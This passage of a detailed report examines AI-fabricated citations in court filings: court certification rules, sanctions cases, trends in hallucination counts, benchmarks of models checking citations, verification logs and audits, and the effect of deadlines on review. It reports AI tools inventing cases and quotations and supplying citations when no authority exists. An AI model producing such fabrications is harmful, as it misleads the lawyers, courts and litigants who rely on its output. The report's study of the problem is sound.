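Some courts based their AI orders on the limits of the software at the time. In 2023, Judge Starr explained that AI platforms "in their current states" were prone to hallucinations and bias. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *General Order No. 11* (2025) likewise says that the platforms "in their current state" lack the accuracy that legal writing requires. This reason weakens as models improve. At least one federal judge, Gabriel Fuentes of Chicago, has withdrawn an AI order as no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

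Henderson reports that Charlotin found court cases involving hallucinated citations fell worldwide in 2026, which Charlotin credits to greater awareness and better models. Walter's figures instead show American courts and lawyers catching hallucinations faster in early 2026 than before, so the fall may have come later in the year or mostly in other countries. Neither count includes errors that nobody noticed.

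More accurate AI tools could greatly reduce the share of briefs with citation errors. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and an AI tool has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of the others. About 26% of such briefs would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the chance of error fell to 0.1% per citation, about 3% would.

The lawyer may think that reading 30 cases for a 3% chance of finding something is a poor use of the client's money, but an opponent facing one of the 300 would disagree. The reviewer is also likely to become less alert as the tool improves.

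A tool's response when no case supports a point matters as well as its average accuracy. If it reports that it found nothing, the lawyer can reconsider the point, but it may supply a citation anyway. The models in Demir's experiment often chose a wrong holding when none of the options was right. A lawyer can test a new tool for this problem by asking it for authority on a few points that courts have clearly rejected.

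Better models could also do some of the checking. Coale told the Fifth Circuit that checking citations by hand was so inaccurate and expensive that nobody had seriously done it for years. That is an exaggeration, but people do make mistakes that software can find. The law students who reviewed default-judgment files, for example, were more accurate with an AI tool. If a program and a lawyer disagree about a quotation, the lawyer should check the decision itself rather than assume either is right.

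How far such results transfer depends on whether someone can look up the answer. Whether a case exists and how a quotation is worded can both be looked up, and a good program connected to a complete database may soon check them better than a person. Florida's rule already allows a program to do this checking, while the Tenth Circuit's insistence on a human may come to look old-fashioned for this part of the work. But whether an old decision supports a new argument is often uncertain until a judge rules, and whether a witness hesitated depends on evidence outside any legal database. Having a person read the main authorities will therefore remain useful for longer than having a person check page numbers.

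Judge Starr gave another reason, which would hold however accurate the software became. Lawyers swear an oath and owe loyalty to their clients, and software does neither.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Researchers could test whether AI certificates reduce false citations by comparing Florida's trial courts. Some of these courts required certificates until June 15, 2026, and others never did. Researchers could randomly sample filings from both groups, before and after that date, and look up every citation. A random sample would avoid the main flaw in the existing counts, which is that they rise when opposing parties look harder for false citations.

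Some fear that judges will distrust a brief whose author discloses AI use. Researchers could test this by giving judges the same brief with and without the disclosure. Court records might show whether certificates lead self-represented litigants to miss deadlines or abandon claims. How much review a new model needs is also a factual question.

Other disagreements are about values. Suppose a certificate halved the number of invented cases but caused one self-represented litigant in 200 to give up a valid claim. People who accepted both numbers could still disagree about whether to keep the certificate. They could also disagree about whether the client, the signer or the opponent should bear the loss from an error that no reasonable check would have found, since all three may be blameless.

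Elefant and Wright think the way a lawyer drafts a brief is the lawyer's own business, while judges who require disclosure think the court is entitled to know. Starr's point about the oath is also a judgment about values. Someone who cares only about accuracy would drop human review once software made fewer mistakes than lawyers, but someone who thinks a person owes the court an honest argument would keep it.

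## How are review rules enforced?

Whichever review rule a court adopts, enforcement nearly always begins with an error in a filing. A judge or opposing party can see a false citation in a brief, but not whether anyone opened the cited cases before filing it. A lawyer who skips the check but files an accurate brief will therefore probably not be caught.

### From a passing remark to a bar referral

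Kusmin Linda Amarsingh, a lawyer who represented herself, sued Frontier Airlines for discrimination after failing to get a seat on an overbooked flight. She lost and appealed to the Tenth Circuit. Frontier's lawyers responded that they were "unable to locate several cases cited by Plaintiff", according to The Denver Gazette's *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026).

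In September 2025, the three appeal judges ordered Amarsingh to explain why she had cited seven cases they had searched for and could not find, and included a quotation that did not exist. This kind of order, called an order to show cause, gives the filer a chance to answer before any penalty. It is normally the first time anyone asks about the review as well as the error.

Amarsingh replied that she had asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit case to support an argument, and it had produced a plausible case name with a made-up holding. She took full responsibility and admitted that she had not compared the quotations with the decisions. On February 9, 2026, the judges ordered her to pay Frontier $1,000 for the expense of responding to the fake citations. They also sent their order to the attorney regulator in Maryland, where she was licensed. They declined to dismiss her appeal as a penalty, but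 she lost it on the merits.

Judge Harris Hartz called her conduct reckless because of her "complete failure" to confirm that the cases existed and supported her points. The judges asked about that missing review only because they could not find the cases.

If 1,000 lawyers each file an AI-drafted brief without opening any of the cited cases, and one brief in ten contains a fabricated citation, 100 briefs will contain fabrications. If opponents and judges spot half of those 100 briefs, 50 lawyers will have to explain themselves and another 50 will go unnoticed. The remaining 900 lawyers also broke their duty to check the citations, but their briefs contain no error for anyone to find.

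### Who notices

The opponent noticed the errors first in *Mata*, in the Sullivan & Cromwell case and in Amarsingh's appeal. That safeguard fails if the opponent is careless too. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, lawyers on both sides filed AI material without checking it. Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned two lawyers from each side in June 2026, according to Plagiarism Today's *Judge Sanctions Both Sides for AI Usage* (2026). Courts are also increasingly criticizing "non-offending counsel", according to a June 2026 ABA Journal article quoted by Currier on an ethics blog.

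Judges sometimes spot citations to nonexistent cases from their own knowledge. In *Whitehall Pharmacy* (2025), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas questioned a motion that relied on *In re Berry Good, LLC*. The case number belonged to a real bankruptcy, but no case of that name existed. Lawyers rarely file that kind of motion in the district, so a supposed local precedent for it stood out. When the judge raised the problem at a hearing, the lawyer admitted it and suggested that AI might be responsible.

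An apology doesn't always prevent a hearing. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a firm whose opponent complained that a key case in its brief seemed to have been "invented out of thin-air". The firm apologized, traced the citation to one of the many lawyers who had worked on it, and promised more training, but the court still set a hearing.

Blaming the software rarely helps a lawyer. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held that a lawyer is responsible for the authorities in a brief "regardless of how they came to appear" there.

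### What the lawyer does after the question

Evasive answers about a mistake can increase a lawyer's penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 for a reply brief with several fabricated citations and for evasive answers about them (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the court as saying it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming".

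The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, imposed harsher penalties in *Lnu v. Blanche* in June 2026. Lawyers in the case had filed a motion to correct their errors without disclosing that they had used AI. The court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the opponent immediately and "disclose its source".

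Correcting a filing requires reading the cited cases, and some lawyers' corrections have left errors in place. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist, then removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize the firm. Masnick reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group, filed a corrected brief with more fake cases.

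Leniency for a prompt confession gives lawyers less reason to check their work before filing, because they may expect an apology to settle the matter. But if judges punished honest and evasive lawyers alike, more lawyers would hide their mistakes, and courts would spend longer finding out what happened. It seems a sensible compromise to reduce the fine for lawyers who are candid but still make them pay the opponent's costs.

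### Fines, fees and suspensions

Most financial penalties are modest. Vaquill analyzed Charlotin's database on October 12, 2026, and found 587 American entries involving a lawyer. Only 158 had a dollar figure above $1, and the median was $3,000. These amounts include both fines and awards of the opponent's legal fees.

Judges have penalized clients as well as lawyers. In *Nguyen v. Savage Enterprises* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ordered a $1,000 payment to the court for citing nonexistent authority. The order names the client, Diane Nguyen, as the payer, although the excuses included her lawyers' heavy workload. Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026) reports that five lawyers had signed the same defective brief and that the judge's penalties included fines of $1,000 to $5,000. Bloomberg Law's *Two More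 Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that a judge in Philadelphia had one lawyer pay $4,000 to a legal charity and told another to share the firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

Oregon's courts have developed a tariff. Shadow AI Watch (2026) gives it as $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a federal judge in Oregon borrowed the state appeals court's formula to fine a lawyer $15,500. The case was *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which three briefs contained 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The arithmetic matches:

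15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500

A tariff makes fines predictable, but it bases them on the number of fake cases the software produced rather than on how badly the lawyer behaved. A lawyer who skipped the same check but got only one fake case would owe $500.

The fine was a small part of the *Couvrette* penalty. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that Stephen Brigandi, the lead lawyer, also had to pay $80,000 of the opponents' legal fees. Tim Murphy, the local lawyer whose participation the court required, had to pay $14,000, though he said he had not written, reviewed, signed or submitted the briefs. After the opponents pointed out the errors, Brigandi deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law they were cited to support. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up.

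The full amount, $110,204.38, was the largest American penalty in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Vaquill (2026) reports that Brigandi had not paid the fine by June 12, 2026, and that the court ordered him to explain why it should not hold him in contempt. The plaintiffs appealed in July.

Law Firm Newswire's *Federal Judge Orders Additional $1.6 Million in Fees in RICO Case* (2025), a press release from the winning side, concerns Tony Pirani, an Arkansas lawyer whom a jury had found liable for racketeering. For missed deadlines and AI-generated filings with fake cases, the judge fined Pirani $1,000, required another lawyer to accompany him in that court for two years, and referred him to the state's disciplinary office. The $1.6 million is sometimes mentioned in connection with ChatGPT, but it covered the winner's fees and costs in the racketeering lawsuit and was mostly unrelated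 to his use of AI.

Some penalties require lawyers to do the review they had not done, which addresses the original failure more directly than a fine does. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a federal magistrate judge struck every filing with hallucinated or incorrect citations and gave the lawyers 60 days to file new versions written entirely by humans, with a certificate of verification. Two firms each had to reimburse $11,747.95 of the opponents' costs. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit required a law firm to certify its filings for two years.

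Judges can also damage a lawyer's professional standing without imposing a fine. In July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, reprimanded, or formally rebuked, the Florida lawyer Anthony Sabatini. Lawyers often have to disclose a reprimand when they ask to appear in another court. A federal judge in Ohio had gone further in February 2026, holding two lawyers in contempt, imposing $7,500 in sanctions and referring them for discipline, according to Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026).

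A referral starts a separate process because usually only the state that licensed a lawyer can take the license away. In Colorado, a disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill in November 2023 for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest on probation. Crabill had found the fake cases before a hearing, failed to alert the court, and falsely blamed an intern. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, about one in five, recorded a professional sanction.

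### When the case ends

In *Couvrette*, the judge also dismissed the lawsuit "with prejudice", which means the plaintiff can't bring it again. Joanne Couvrette had sought $12 million in a dispute with her brothers over the family winery. The opponents argued that she had probably used the AI herself, and neither she nor Brigandi offered any evidence against that.

Other courts have ended cases too. In December 2025, the Tenth Circuit dismissed a self-represented litigant's appeal because the brief cited 11 fictitious cases. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* covers a case in which a federal court in Manhattan entered a default judgment.

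The judges reached the merits of the appeal by a lawyer in Amarsingh's position, but the litigant without a lawyer lost her appeal because of fake citations. Her filing had more fake cases, and the two filings differed in other ways. Still, dismissal is a poor penalty for someone who did not know that a chatbot could invent law. It makes more sense when a party has ignored a warning or tried to conceal the problem, as in *Couvrette*.

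### Did the cases fall in 2026?

Most published counts of these cases, including several that appear to conflict, come from Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which tracks court decisions, not filings. It includes a decision if the court makes more than a passing reference to AI use and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. Some entries involve only suspected AI use, and many of the cases ended in a warning.

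*LexisNexis exec says it's a matter of time* (Paoli, 2025) reported 376 cases in September 2025. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported 712 by December 29. The database itself showed 1,455 on May 17, 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by November 23.

Robert also reports 462, 435 and 376 cases in the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin's view that cases are falling is based on these numbers. Demir, however, wrote in October that the cases "keep growing", and found that 1,264 of the 2,203 then listed came from 2026.

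Both descriptions are accurate, because 2026 has produced more decisions than all previous years combined, but fewer in each successive quarter. Robert and Demir are evidently sorting the same decisions by date, since subtracting the 2026 quarters from Robert's total leaves 944 cases for earlier years, and Demir's figures leave 939.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reported in June that filings with fabricated citations were growing steadily. However, its chart shows a cumulative total, which cannot fall, and the paper predates the third quarter. In the National Law Review, Ryan Walter reported more than 1,500 American cases by early June, but this is probably the worldwide total mislabeled as American. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put the American total at 1,058 at the start of June, and Vaquill found only 1,492 in October.

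Late additions make it harder to tell how much the number of cases has really fallen. Charlotin's database held 712 decisions at the end of 2025 and now holds about 940 from that period, nearly a third more. The third quarter of 2026 would need 86 more cases, or 23%, to match the first, so some or all of the difference could disappear as more decisions are added. The drop since October is larger, to little more than half the third quarter's daily rate, but the newest weeks are also the least complete.

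Decisions also lag behind filings. The Tenth Circuit questioned Amarsingh's brief in September 2025 and penalized her in February 2026, so a brief from 2025 counts as a 2026 case. Decisions this autumn will often concern briefs from the spring or summer. As fake citations become routine, judges may also ignore them or deal with them in a single line, which would keep the decision out of the database.

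The number of decisions appears to have stopped rising in the first half of 2026 and may now be falling. AI drafting was still spreading at the time, so even a steady number suggests that courts were finding fewer fabrications per AI-assisted filing. Filings may still have been inaccurate, because a misdescribed real case is less likely to be noticed than a nonexistent one.

### Do sanctions deter?

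American decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 12, 2026, according to Vaquill. This growth followed wide publicity for the *Mata* fine, so publicity and fines did not stop lawyers from filing false citations. But lawyers' use of AI was also growing quickly, and nobody knows how many more false citations they would have filed without the threat of a penalty.

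The recent fall is not clear evidence of deterrence either, because Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools. But earlier models did not improve steadily in a study that Demir cites. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o release in 2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The experiment ended before 2026, so Charlotin may still be right about the latest tools.

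A rough calculation suggests why small fines might not change behavior. In the imaginary group of 1,000 lawyers, an unchecked brief had a 5% chance of leading to an order to explain. About 27% of the American decisions involving lawyers listed a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000, so the expected penalty is about $40 per unchecked brief. At five minutes per citation, a lawyer who doesn't check a brief with 30 citations saves two and a half hours.

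The median leaves out the effect of a few very large awards, and the calculation omits consequences that many lawyers fear more, such as a bar referral, a lost client or their name in a public database. The calculation also treats lawyers as weighing the risk in advance, but Amarsingh and others assumed the output was right. Even so, doubling the chance of detection raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine does, and it exposes more errors before a judge relies on them.

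In Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), the law professor Oliver Roberts argues that because no central body collects the data, courts can't judge whether larger fines, disclosure orders or bar referrals work best. Roberts also asserts that the current response has failed to deter, but by his own reasoning, supporting that claim would require the same missing data.

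### Can software find the errors?

Automated checking could raise the chance of detection cheaply if it were accurate enough. To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 short passages. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were AI-written statements of what a case decided, and 42 of these were correct.

The errors included nonexistent cases, case names that did not match the citation, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misdescribed holdings. Five models searched for them in 390 of the passages. In the main version of the test, each model worked as an agent and could take up to 30 steps per passage to search the web and look up cases in CourtListener, a free legal database.

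GPT-5 found the most. It had a recall of 84.4%, which means that it flagged 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision, was 55.0%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the formula for F1 makes it possible to work backwards:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

precision = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (2 × 0.844 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

GPT-5's reported precision was 40.8%, so about three in five of its flags were false alarms. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers for many decisions are available only in paid databases.

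Liu and colleagues also tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in the company's coding tool. It reached 76.1% precision and 62.8% recall, so it raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors.

Both results come from a dataset in which 1,107 of 4,499 citations, about a quarter, were false. Most real briefs surely contain a far smaller share. The table shows the results for 1,000 citations if each model flagged false and correct ones at the same rates as in the dataset. It assumes one flag per citation, so the results are approximate.

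| Model and number of false citations | False citations caught | Correct citations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 246 false | 208 | 301 | 41% |
| GPT-5, 10 false | 8 | 396 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 246 false | 154 | 49 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 10 false | 6 | 64 | 9% |

If 1% of citations are false, a clerk using GPT-5 would have to check about 50 flagged citations to find one false one, and a clerk using Opus 4.8 would have to check about 11. Using Opus 4.8 might be worthwhile, because the clerk would look up 70 of every 1,000 citations instead of all of them. But a court that automatically rejected every flagged brief would mostly reject accurate ones.

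Better access to cases would remove some false alarms. CourtListener had no record of 132 of the correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, flagged 65.9% of these, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A few apparent false alarms were correct, since the software found more than ten mistakes by the original human authors.

Demir's later experiment with missing holdings covered newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting the best generative model's answer only when a decision model agreed, and sending the other items to a person for review, halved the generative model's wrong citations. Neither study covers the AI companies' strongest current models, which might do considerably better.

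### Proof that somebody checked

A citation checker finds errors but can't show whether anyone reviewed the work. Several other measures would leave evidence of the review, or at least make it harder to skip.

| Device | What it can prove | Main cost | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to each authority | The filer located a real document | A few minutes per brief, and database access | Almost nothing |
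| Copy of each authority | The same, if the court can verify the copy | Larger files, and matching software | Almost nothing |
| Verification log | Someone recorded a check of each citation | Time to fill it in | Names, dates, and any notes about weak cases |
| Saved AI drafts and prompts | What the tool produced and what the filer changed | Storage and security | The lawyer's thinking and client confidences |
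| Random audit | Whether selected filings are accurate or have a log | Clerks' time | Whatever the auditor may ask for |
| Mandatory reporting of sanctions | How often courts punish AI errors | Small, for court staff | Little, if courts publish totals only |

Links to cited cases and copies of them, including those in Walter's plan, mostly guard against citations to cases that do not exist. They do less to ensure that lawyers read real cases, because a lawyer can attach a decision without reading it. Shay Elbaum's narrower proposal, described in Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026), would avoid most of the paperwork by requiring copies only of unpublished cases, which are the hardest for an opponent or judge to find.

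The burden of checking citations depends heavily on public access to the law. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and one tribunal there said that checking a case takes "a simple search". In the United States, Liu and colleagues note, commercial services can charge up to $100 per query, and the free collections have gaps. A rule requiring links to cited cases would be easy for a large firm to follow but could stop a self-represented litigant from citing a genuine case.

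A verification log comes closest to recording the review. It might list each authority, who opened it, when, and which page supports the point. A dishonest lawyer could invent the entries, but inventing them one by one is harder to explain as an oversight than signing a general certificate. Saved drafts, including those of police reports, show what a person changed but not whether anyone consulted a source.

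Logs and drafts also raise confidentiality questions. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. A list of citations and times reveals little, but a prompt asking for the weakest point in the client's story could reveal a great deal to the opponent.

Privilege may depend on who used the AI tool and how. LexisNexis' *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* reports that a Manhattan judge found a defendant had waived privilege by using a general-purpose chatbot to help prepare his case. LexisNexis sells a competing product to lawyers. A defendant's use of a public chatbot is also different from a lawyer's use of a secure system. Still, the ruling is a reason to keep prompts out of any log a court might see.

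Roberts proposes that Congress require the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish totals of AI-related sanctions, as it already does for certain sanctions in bankruptcy cases. This would cost little and be more complete than a database that one researcher compiles from tips and searches. But the totals would cover only federal courts and only the errors that judges punished, and they would not prove anything about a particular brief. If the total fell, it would be unclear whether lawyers had become more careful or judges had become more tolerant.

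Random audits would help estimate how many briefs contain fabricated citations. If clerks checked 400 randomly chosen briefs and found fabricated citations in 3%, the true share would probably be between about 1% and 5%. Repeating the audit each year would show whether that share had changed.

An audit could also catch a skipped check that caused no error, if lawyers had to keep a log of their checks. They would not file the log, but a judge could ask to see it privately in a small share of cases. A lawyer without a log would have to explain why, even if the brief was accurate. For a court that receives 10,000 briefs a year, auditing 1% of them at two and a half hours each would take 250 hours of staff time.

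## What happens to review when time is short?

Generative AI has cut the time it takes to write a brief far more than the time it takes to check one. Previously, a lawyer with three hours before a deadline usually had to file something short. That lawyer can now produce a long brief with dozens of authorities in minutes, and then has to decide how many of them to read. The court rules compared earlier contain no exception for urgent filings, so they require the same checks however close the deadline is.

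### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that efficiency gains from AI "will be met by a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" its output, so that its net value to lawyers will often be negligible. Joshua Yuvaraj teaches law at the University of Auckland, although some American commentary calls the paper a Cornell study. The underlying formula is simple:

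net value = savings from using AI − cost of checking its output

The savings from using AI include lawyers' time, salaries and other resources. The cost of verification covers checking whether the output is accurate, complete and relevant. Yuvaraj expects this cost to be high because nothing in the design of AI models ties their output to the facts, users can't see how they produce an answer, and lawyers owe strict duties of honesty to the court.

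In a later commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj rightly calls the claim a hypothesis, since nobody has timed the work. A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects to the lack of such data. It also argues that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and partners' drafts, so AI creates no new duty and only changes where the checking happens. A commenter answered that searching for a nonexistent case is new work, because textbooks and older decisions don't cite invented cases.

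The two sides disagree partly about what to count as savings. Suppose a brief takes 16 hours by hand, including reading cases. With AI, it takes one hour to draft and ten to check. The lawyer saves 15 hours on research and writing but spends ten on checking, for a net saving of five hours. A specialist who already knows the cases might write the same brief by hand in nine hours, and would lose two hours by using AI and checking all of it.

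Yuvaraj's stronger claim is that the burden of checking grows with the time saved. It doesn't have to, because a tool that drafts in five minutes instead of an hour doesn't make more mistakes just because it is faster. But faster drafting encourages longer briefs, and Liu and colleagues found that newer versions of ChatGPT cited more cases per document. Lawyers who trust a tool may also use it for more important work, where an error does more harm.

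### When the paradox holds

The paradox depends heavily on whether a quick, well-defined check exists. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about university mathematics, argues that handing work to AI can be quite safe when such a check exists, but that open-ended checking can take nearly as much skill as doing the work. In law, confirming that a decision exists is a quick, well-defined check, while finding out whether a brief has overlooked a better argument is open-ended.

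Law Journal Newsletters (2026) divides the work by importance instead, with low-stakes tasks taking little effort to check and core legal work taking a lot. That is a reasonable first guess, but a task's importance doesn't always match the effort needed to check it. An invented case can ruin a brief, but a lawyer with a good database can spot it in a minute.

The evidence is mixed, and it fits this distinction. The Minnesota law students who checked Gemini's output against five supplied sources finished sooner and wrote better memos. An earlier experiment by Schwarcz and Choi, cited in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), also found that AI helped law students draft faster. But Draft One saved no time in the New Hampshire police trial, where officers had to compare a draft with a recording and their own memory. The paradox therefore seems to apply to some legal tasks, but not to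 legal work as a whole.

Lawyers may also skip the check, which makes AI look more valuable than it is. Hundreds of American decisions have penalized lawyers for not checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers do check, because courts have made skipping it worse for them than doing it, but these decisions suggest that this is too optimistic. Checking is also harder to justify near a deadline, because every hour spent on it leaves less time to improve the argument.

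### A brief with three hours left

Suppose an AI-assisted brief cites 40 authorities, quotes them 30 times, and makes 60 statements about what they decided. The review times below are assumptions.

| Check | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| The quotation is accurate | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| The authority supports the statement | 60 | 8 | 480 |
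| All checks | | | 610 |

The full review takes a little over ten hours, or about 15 minutes per authority. In Xira's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* (2025), the lawyer Stephen Embry guesses that checking 25 citations could take eight hours, or about 19 minutes each. His estimate is no better supported than the figures in the table. A lawyer who opens each case once and does all three checks together would need less time, and one who has to use free databases would need more.

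With three hours left, the lawyer can confirm that every authority exists and check every quotation in 130 minutes. That leaves 50 minutes, enough to check six of the 60 statements. If one statement in ten misdescribes its case, the brief contains six such errors, and checking six statements at random would find fewer than one on average.

The lawyer can do better by checking the six statements that matter most to the argument. Deleting quotations also helps. With all 30 gone, the lawyer could check 17 statements instead of six. But the lawyer has to delete the whole sentence containing each quotation, because removing only the quotation marks leaves an unchecked claim in the brief.

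Shortening the brief helps even more. A version with 12 authorities, 9 quotations and 18 statements would take 183 minutes to check completely. It would make fewer points, but the lawyer would have read the support for all of them.

How much of this work the lawyer must do depends on the court. In Florida, the 130 minutes would probably be enough for the lawyer to sign truthfully, since the signature covers only whether authorities exist and are accurately cited. From January 2027, lawyers in the Tenth Circuit will apparently also need to check that the decisions support the arguments, which takes most of the ten hours. The Tenth Circuit's rule is more useful, but a hurried lawyer is more likely to break it because it takes longer to follow.

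### What time pressure does to a reviewer

A deadline might also make people more willing to believe what an AI tool writes. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, as part of their research on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Cognitive surrender is closely related to automation bias.

Researchers gave 485 people reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. The researchers randomly assigned 228 participants a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle and let the other 257 take as long as they liked. Everyone also answered one puzzle without the assistant.

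| Result | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct answers with AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate but no more likely to follow wrong advice. They already followed it about three times in four when they consulted the assistant. The rate might have been higher among the answers people actually gave, because the researchers counted puzzles that timed out as incorrect and may also have counted some of them as not following the AI.

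In *Cognitive Surrender*, Abioye (2026) tells lawyers that time pressure "tripled the likelihood of cognitive surrender" in this research, but the experiment found no such increase. Abioye works for Mary Technology, which sells litigation software with a "verification layer" as the remedy.

The experiment tested whether hurried people reason less about an answer. It did not test whether they stop opening the sources, because participants had nothing to look up. The result is therefore less reassuring for lawyers than it looks, since a lawyer with three hours left may be as skeptical as ever and still leave 54 statements unread.

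In another experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Of 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group still followed most of the AI's wrong advice, but rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback.

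The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters for courts because sanctions give lawyers a financial reason to be careful, but lawyers rarely get feedback. If nobody notices that a filing misdescribes a case, the lawyer who filed it has no reason to think the review failed.

The same experiment suggests that a hurried lawyer can't rely much on instinct to choose what to check. Participants felt more confident when the AI was available, and about equally confident whether its advice was right or wrong. Within each condition, though, more confident answers were somewhat more likely to be correct.

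Warnings have a limited effect too. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a study in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both kinds of task. The warning about summaries made them significantly more likely to check the summaries, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect.

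Some students said they already trusted AI at mathematics. Others blamed the time limits, which the researchers set to imitate real deadlines. These are the students' own explanations, and the article doesn't describe a comparison group with unlimited time. Still, the result on summaries is mildly encouraging for courts, because checking a summary against its source is much closer to legal review than solving an equation is.

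### Lawyers who blamed the deadline

Lawyers often mention deadlines when courts ask them to explain fabricated citations. In May 2026, a partner at a litigation firm told a federal judge in California that he had used Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). The motion contained fabricated quotations.

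Lawyers for a party in Michigan had to file about 1,500 pages of exhibits by midnight when their internet connection failed. They said their usual verification had missed incorrect text that AI had put in the short descriptions after five cases, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. Reviewers in a hurry get to errors like these last.

A lawyer in Indiana told the court that he had asked a paralegal to draft a brief and, because of a three-day deadline, had no time to review the draft carefully. He appears to be the lawyer in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Report and Recommendation* who conceded that two citations in a brief filed on July 31, 2025 did not exist. Three days is enough time to look up two cases, even if it may be too little to write a good brief. The magistrate judge recommended a $7,500 sanction. Law360's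 *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center et al* (2026) reports that the district judge reduced it to $2,000 in May 2026, citing recent guidance from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago.

In *Kaur v. Desso*, an emergency case in upstate New York, a lawyer was trying to stop a client's deportation. According to internetcases' *Immigration attorney hit with sanctions for using Claude*, he was working on an expedited schedule while he had a respiratory infection. He used Claude to draft an additional brief and did not verify its quotations, although he knew that AI tools could invent them.

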